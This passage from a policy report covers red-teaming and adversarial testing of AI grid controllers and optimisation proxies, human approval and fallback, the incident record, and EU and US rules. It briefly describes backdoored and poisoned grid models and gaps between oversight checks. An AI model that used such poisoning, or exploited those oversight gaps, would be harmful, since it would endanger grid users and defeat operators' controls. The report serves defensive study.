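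*Smart Grid Security* (2024) comes somewhat closer to transmission. Its developers used a real-time hardware simulator to test a learned defender on 14-, 37- and 39-bus grids, the largest representing New England's. They also ran conventional protection under attack, and on the 14-bus grid it let the generators' average frequency fall below the safety limit and then past the point where customers' equipment may be damaged. This helps show what a learned defender has to improve on, but the developers chose the attacks themselves.

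### Later exercises and test facilities

SPADES's successor, MAGIC, addresses the red team's main finding. Its aims, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Mitigation via Analytics for Inverter-Grid Cybersecurity (MAGIC)*, include extending the learned controller to a wide range of operating conditions and building software to test the controller's security. NRECA's *Tech Insights Project MAGIC* (2025) says that the National Renewable Energy Laboratory, since renamed NLR, attacks simulated utility systems while algorithms from Cornell University and the University of Central Florida defend them.

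The roles in MAGIC are less separate than they were in SPADES. NLR's *Security of Artificial Intelligence*, updated in February 2026, says that NLR is developing the red-team method with Cornell Tech, part of the university whose algorithms are being tested, and that the tests will be done in collaboration with the AI's developers. This collaboration should make failures easier to diagnose and repair, but it gives the developers more influence over what counts as a fair test. Hardware tests had not yet taken place at the time of the update. According to NRECA's *MAGIC Project*, they will use a Siemens microgrid management system, so the company that supplied the SPADES red team now supplies the platform. No results from MAGIC's red team appear to be public yet.

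Sandia National Laboratories has taken hardware testing further, though without reporting a separate red team. *As data-center demand grows, Sandia advances AI controls to keep voltage steady* describes how engineers connected an AI voltage controller to commercial inverters and batteries, then tried it at two sites in Lubbock, Texas. The laboratory tests included late messages and slow data links, which the one-way SPADES set-up could not test. In the field, the team compared a full day with the controller on and a full day with it off. Voltage at the site typically ran about 5% above normal, and the controller brought it closer to the target. Differences in weather or demand between the two days could account for some of the improvement, and the controller did not face a determined opponent on either day.

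American laboratories are also building facilities that others can use. At Idaho National Laboratory, a voluntary programme, TAIGR, will test AI for grid operation, with access to a full-scale test grid of up to 138 kilovolts. Huffman (2025) reported in *TAIGR* that the programme's working groups had not yet developed the test procedures. At Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, utilities and suppliers can upload models to a testbed called Mjölnir for adversarial tests. According to the Department of Energy's *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026), users can compare the robustness of different models there. In July, the Department of Energy (2026) announced an extension, Stormbreaker, for language models and AI agents.

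These announcements describe what the facilities can do but give no results for a named grid controller or OPF proxy. A shared testbed would make results easier to compare, but a supplier that uploads its own model and keeps the results private has not had it independently tested in the way that SPADES was. Since SPADES, no American laboratory appears to have published a completed exercise in which a separate team attacked a learned grid controller.

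Staff of the grid operators RTE (France), 50Hertz (Germany) and National Grid ESO (Britain) helped write the benchmark by Marchesini and colleagues. The staff's experience shaped its control rules and safety limits, but the benchmark is not a red-team exercise.

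## Use on real grids, recorded failures and legal requirements

As of late 2026, grid operators mostly use trained models to forecast demand, process applications and advise their staff. No transmission operator appears to have announced that it lets an optimisation proxy or a learned controller act without human approval. Almost all the failures described so far therefore happened in simulation. The main European rules for riskier uses do not apply until December 2027.

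### What operators use now

*First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO* (Khan, 2026), by PJM's chief strategy officer, describes HyperQ, an AI tool that PJM deployed with Google's Tapestry. HyperQ reviews applications to connect new power plants and flags missing items, such as proof that the applicant controls the site. An error could delay a project, but it could not overload a line the same day. Khan says PJM and its members could also use AI to plan outages, improve forecasts and check how well generators follow dispatch, but that PJM is "not talking about autonomous operation of the grid". *Machine Learning Curves* (Walton, 2026) reports that the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, is working with MIT on machine learning for planning new connections.

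*Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) reports that utilities use AI more widely for forecasting demand and deciding which equipment to maintain first. It adds that results that are uneven or that nobody can audit are holding back broader use. Forecasts issue no commands, but they can still cause harm because the dispatch software takes them as an input. The backdoored solar forecasts described earlier raised costs and caused voltage violations even though a conventional optimiser made every decision.

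Automatic control by a learned model is much rarer. The clearest public example is Sandia's trial of a voltage controller at two sites in Texas. The controller adjusted local inverters and batteries, not regional dispatch.

### Research programmes in the United States and Europe

The Genesis Mission, led by the US Department of Energy, applies AI to science and engineering. One of its first 26 challenges concerns the grid, where the department hopes to speed up decisions in planning, connection, operation and security by a factor of 20 to 100. The first round, in July, included nearly 300 projects, according to *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (U.S. Department of Energy, 2026). NLR won 12 of them, including one on optimising utilities in Alaska (NLR, 2026). Some of the money will pay for tools that support operators in real time, according to *AI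 Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026).

The largest grid project with published details is a three-year, $14.2 million effort to build a foundation model called GridFM. Its goal, according to Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Brookhaven Lab to Lead $14M AI Project for Nation's Electric Grid*, is to simulate a billion scenarios in 24 hours, mainly to study how the grid would handle new loads. The partners include New York's grid operator and several utilities, so the model may reach practical use sooner than most academic work.

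GridFM's target is a billion scenarios a day, or about 11,600 a second. The standard solver in the 200-bus test described earlier took 290 milliseconds per case, or about 300,000 cases a day, so matching the target would take about 3,400 copies. Planners could not re-solve every scenario, but they could re-solve those the model flags as overloads, at about five minutes per thousand cases. That would expose false alarms but not missed overloads. To find those, planners would also have to re-solve a sample of the scenarios the model had classified as safe.

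GridFM will also depend on data from many sources. More than 150 organisations have contributed to the wider initiative, and utilities supply operating data. These data should ease the shortage of realistic training cases, but they make it harder to assume that training is secure, since one team can hardly verify every record.

The EU and Switzerland fund AI4REALNET, a project that develops AI assistants for the operators of power grids and other networks. The project supported the work on robustness measures by Tjhay and colleagues. In their design, a dispatcher checks the grid every five minutes and chooses a problem to get help with, such as an overloaded line. The assistant recommends an action, with its predicted effect and a confidence level. The dispatcher can accept the recommendation, ask for an explanation, or look for another action with conventional power-flow software. A second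 EU project, AI-EFFECT, is building shared facilities for testing energy AI before deployment.

The table sorts these examples by how directly the model can affect the grid.

| Use | Example | Stage | What the model can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processing applications | HyperQ at PJM | In service | Which applications staff examine more closely |
| Planning | ERCOT with MIT; GridFM | Development and research | Which connections and reinforcements planners favour |
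| Forecasting | Demand forecasts at utilities | In service | Inputs to scheduling and dispatch |
| Advice in real time | AI4REALNET assistant | Research | What the dispatcher considers; the dispatcher decides |
| Automatic control | Sandia's voltage controller | Field trial | Settings of local inverters and batteries |

### Human approval, solver checks and fallback

Human approval is a stronger safeguard for occasional advice than for routine dispatch. A five-minute cycle produces 288 decisions a day. A dispatcher who spent two minutes on each would need 9.6 hours a day, so software would have to do most of the checking. The confidence figure that accompanies a recommendation also needs separate testing. For example, GridSFM's output included no warning when Jolotia and Pareek raised demand beyond what their solver could meet.

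American rules already require some checking, whichever software chose the dispatch. Under mandatory standards for the high-voltage grid written by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), control rooms must have certified human operators in real-time positions. They must also assess the grid's present state, and its state after possible outages, at least every 30 minutes. If a proxy returned the 84 MW answer in the one-line grid, this assessment would reveal the overload. But if assessments were 30 minutes apart, the proxy could make six dispatch decisions between them. The gap would be much shorter in control rooms that check every five or six minutes, as California and New England did in the figures given earlier.

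A solver check also uses the same data as the model, so in the earlier example of under-reported demand, it would pass the dispatch that left the town short of power. The shortage would show up in the grid's frequency, which operators measure separately. Protection equipment then limits the damage, though it does so by disconnecting lines or customers.

Khan's account of PJM describes no fallback rule for AI tools, presumably because none of the tools in use there issues a dispatch. An operator that used a proxy would need a rule for returning to the conventional solver, including how long to wait for the proxy's answer and who decides to switch. Its staff would also need to practise the switch. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* lists a New York audit of utilities' AI use that cited their "growing dependency" on AI as a risk.

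### The incident record

There appear to be no public reports of a learned grid optimiser failing in service or being attacked. This is weak evidence of safety, mainly because so few such systems exist. Suppose ten proxies had each run for a year without a serious failure. By the reasoning used earlier for 5,000 clean tests, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate would be about 3/10 per proxy per year, or about one failure every three years for each proxy. If only one failure in five became public, an empty public record would be consistent with as many as 1.5 failures per proxy per year. In fact, there may be no proxies choosing dispatches on transmission grids, in which case the record gives no information about their failure rate.

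Failures may also go unrecognised. One expert told Wilden that most utilities could not reconstruct what information an AI system had used, what it had done and why. After an overload, investigators at such a utility might blame a bad forecast or a dispatcher's decision without discovering that a model had contributed. A model that only makes power too expensive, as the poisoned LOOP-LC did, causes no blackout that would prompt an investigation.

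Even when a utility identifies the cause, the public may not learn of it. American utilities must report cyber incidents affecting important control systems to the industry's information-sharing centre and to CISA, which keep the details confidential. The Department of Energy publishes basic facts about major disturbances, such as the place, time and size, but these are too brief to show whether a faulty model was involved. Secrecy is justified because a detailed account could help an attacker, but it also prevents outside researchers from counting failures.

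Past attacks are also a poor guide to future ones because general-purpose AI has made attacks easier to plan. *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that three of the ten models tested by the security company Frenos produced workable plans for attacking industrial systems in about 90% of attempts, though the test did not concern learned grid optimisers. Department of Energy officials say that AI is also helping them find weaknesses in the grid (*Energy Department leans on AI to harden the grid, military installations*, Federal News Network, 2026).

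### Which grid systems European law covers

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, places its strictest technical duties on "high-risk" systems. These duties were due to apply to electricity from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027, citing delays in establishing the technical standards and national authorities needed for compliance. The amendment has been in force since 27 July 2026, so no grid company yet has to meet the Act's high-risk requirements.

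The requirements will apply to systems already in use on the new date only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private utility that installed a proxy in November 2027 could therefore keep it outside the rules for years. Some proxies need retraining whenever the grid layout changes, and the amended article does not specify whether this counts as a significant change in design.

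A system is high-risk if it is intended for use as a "safety component" in managing or operating the electricity supply. Under the amended definition, a component qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. The law excludes systems used solely for the non-safety aspects of optimisation, efficiency or automation, unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

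These provisions give conflicting indications of whether an optimisation proxy is high-risk. Its purpose is to lower cost, which suggests that it isn't. But if its answers went straight to the generators, a failure could overload lines and cut off supply to hospitals, which suggests that it is. If a conventional solver checked every answer and replaced the bad ones, a failure might only waste computing time. On a plausible reading, the same neural network could therefore be high-risk in one control room and not in another.

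The Commission's guidelines are meant to settle such cases, but they were still a draft in September 2026. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) acknowledges that even the final version will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) describes the draft's approach as narrow. A safety component must directly protect the infrastructure, so tools that only inform or optimise do not qualify. The draft also limits the rules to companies that their government has designated as "critical entities". Those companies can require high-risk compliance in the purchase contract, but they need not tell a supplier of their status, so without such a clause a developer might not know that the Act's high-risk duties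 applied to its product.

The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* gives draft examples for electricity. It classes a system as high-risk if it detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions on load distribution, stability or shutdown. It does not class demand forecasting as high-risk, and it also exempts a system that warns the control room of an approaching outage, on the grounds that the warning only adds to the operator's options.

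The draft's example on forecasts of grid imbalance is the hardest to defend. The draft states that a faulty forecast could lead to poor dispatch and affect grid stability, but it classifies the system as not high-risk because the link to harm is indirect. This is hard to reconcile with the amended law, under which a system qualifies if its failure would endanger health and safety. The consultation on the draft closed on 23 June, about two weeks before the EU signed the amendment, so the final version may treat this case differently.

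None of the electricity examples covers a model that itself chooses a dispatch or switches lines. The AI4REALNET assistant is also hard to classify. Tjhay and colleagues call congestion management a high-risk task, and relieving an overloaded line protects equipment. But the assistant only makes recommendations, which is the draft's reason for excluding the outage-warning tool.

### What Article 15 requires

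Article 15 is the part of the Act closest to red teaming. It requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life (European Commission, *Article 15*). Developers must state in the instructions how accurate the system is and which metrics they used. The system must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults within it or in its surroundings. Backup plans are one permitted way to achieve this, so a conventional solver on standby would count in a developer's favour.

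The article names several of the attacks tested in earlier sections. Where appropriate, developers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes and attacks on confidentiality. The article describes attackers as unauthorised third parties who exploit weaknesses in the system. This description fits someone who falsifies meter readings better than a large consumer who switches on a real load at a damaging moment, because the consumer is entitled to use power. The duty to withstand faults in the system's surroundings might cover the resulting stress, but the article doesn't mention such behaviour.

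Article 15 sets no numerical thresholds, such as a limit on how far a dispatch may exceed a line's rating or the number of attacks a model must withstand. It requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and methods of measurement. Tjhay and colleagues designed their measures to help fill this gap, but the measures have no thresholds yet. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) also find legal shortcomings in these provisions in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*.

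Without agreed measures, a developer can largely choose what to declare. For a proxy like the linear regression described earlier, a developer could declare only the cost error, which would be accurate but would give the buyer no information about broken limits. A regulator could object that feasibility is also a "relevant" measure, but would have to argue this case by case.

The amended Act also treats a system as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements if it satisfies the corresponding conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's general law on the security of digital products. This does not apply to Article 15's accuracy and robustness requirements, which would still cover a proxy's failure on an unfamiliar grid layout even if its software were secure.

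Other articles require risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. Automatic logs would help with the problem that Wilden's expert described, since investigators could recover a system's inputs and outputs. Developers of high-risk systems must also report serious incidents to national authorities, so officials should learn more about failures, though the public may not.

### American rules and voluntary standards

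The United States has no federal equivalent of Article 15 for grid AI. NERC's standards are binding, but they regulate the operator and its computers, not the quality of a trained model. Its security standards require utilities to control access to important systems, manage changes to them and report incidents. These requirements would cover a learned optimiser in a control room like any other software there, but a utility could meet all of them with a model that breaks line limits whenever a line is out for maintenance.

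The federal agencies' documents on AI are mostly advice. The AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is voluntary and gives organisations a process for identifying, measuring and managing risks. NIST also publishes a classification of attacks on machine learning, including input manipulation and poisoning. In December 2025, CISA and partner agencies published guidance on AI in operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment. It recommends human oversight and a safe fallback for when the AI fails. A 2024 assessment by the Department of Energy's cybersecurity office divided the risks of AI to energy systems into accidental failures, attacks on AI, attacks that use AI, and compromised suppliers.

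The more technical international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2 describes how to use formal methods, such as the certified bounds discussed earlier, to assess a neural network's robustness. Tjhay and colleagues relate two of its properties to their own measures. Stability is whether the output stays consistent when the input varies, which they test by counting changed actions. Reachability is whether the system can enter a forbidden state, which they assess using survival time. They point out that the standard mainly suits classification and prediction tasks and provides no performance measures for these properties. Their own tests sample disturbances, so they do not provide the proofs the standard was written for.

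| Document | Status in December 2026 | What it asks of a learned grid method |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Binding on high-risk electricity systems from 2 December 2027 | Appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, with declared accuracy measures |
| European Commission guidelines | Not binding | Help in deciding whether a system is high-risk |
| NERC standards | Binding | Secure systems, certified operators and regular assessments of the grid, whatever software is in use |
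| NIST framework | Voluntary | A process for managing risk |
| CISA's guidance on operational technology | Advice | Human oversight and a safe fallback |
| Department of Energy assessment | Advice | Attention to accidents, attacks and suppliers |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Voluntary, unless a law or contract requires it | Formal analysis of properties such as stability |

None of these documents sets a pass mark for a learned optimiser or controller. A utility can set its own now in a purchase contract, which would bind the supplier. The contract could, for example, limit the worst certified overload or require an independent search for failures. Small utilities may lack the expertise to write such a contract.

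The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, scheduled a public workshop on AI in the electricity system for 26 October 2026. Georgia Tech's *GT Cybersecurity Expert Helping to Chart the Future of AI* (2026) lists the planned topics as current uses, cooperation between people and AI, cybersecurity, data centres, the workforce and future research. Saman Zonouz, a member of the planning committee who was due to lead the cybersecurity session, argues that engineers should build a grid that keeps running safely when the AI has failed or an attacker has taken control of it, rather than aim for an AI system that can never fail.
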